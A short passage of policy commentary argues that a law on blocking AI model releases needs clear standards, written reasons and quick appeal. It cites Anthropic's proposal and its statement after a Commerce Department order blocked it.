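A useful law would have set a standard for blocking a model, required written reasons, let the developer appeal quickly, and stopped officials from using export controls to bypass that process. Anthropic proposed such a power in June, only days before it became the target of an arbitrary block. In its statement on the day of the order, the company repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Even if Congress had done everything Anthropic asked for in 2024 on time, Commerce could still have sent the same letter.
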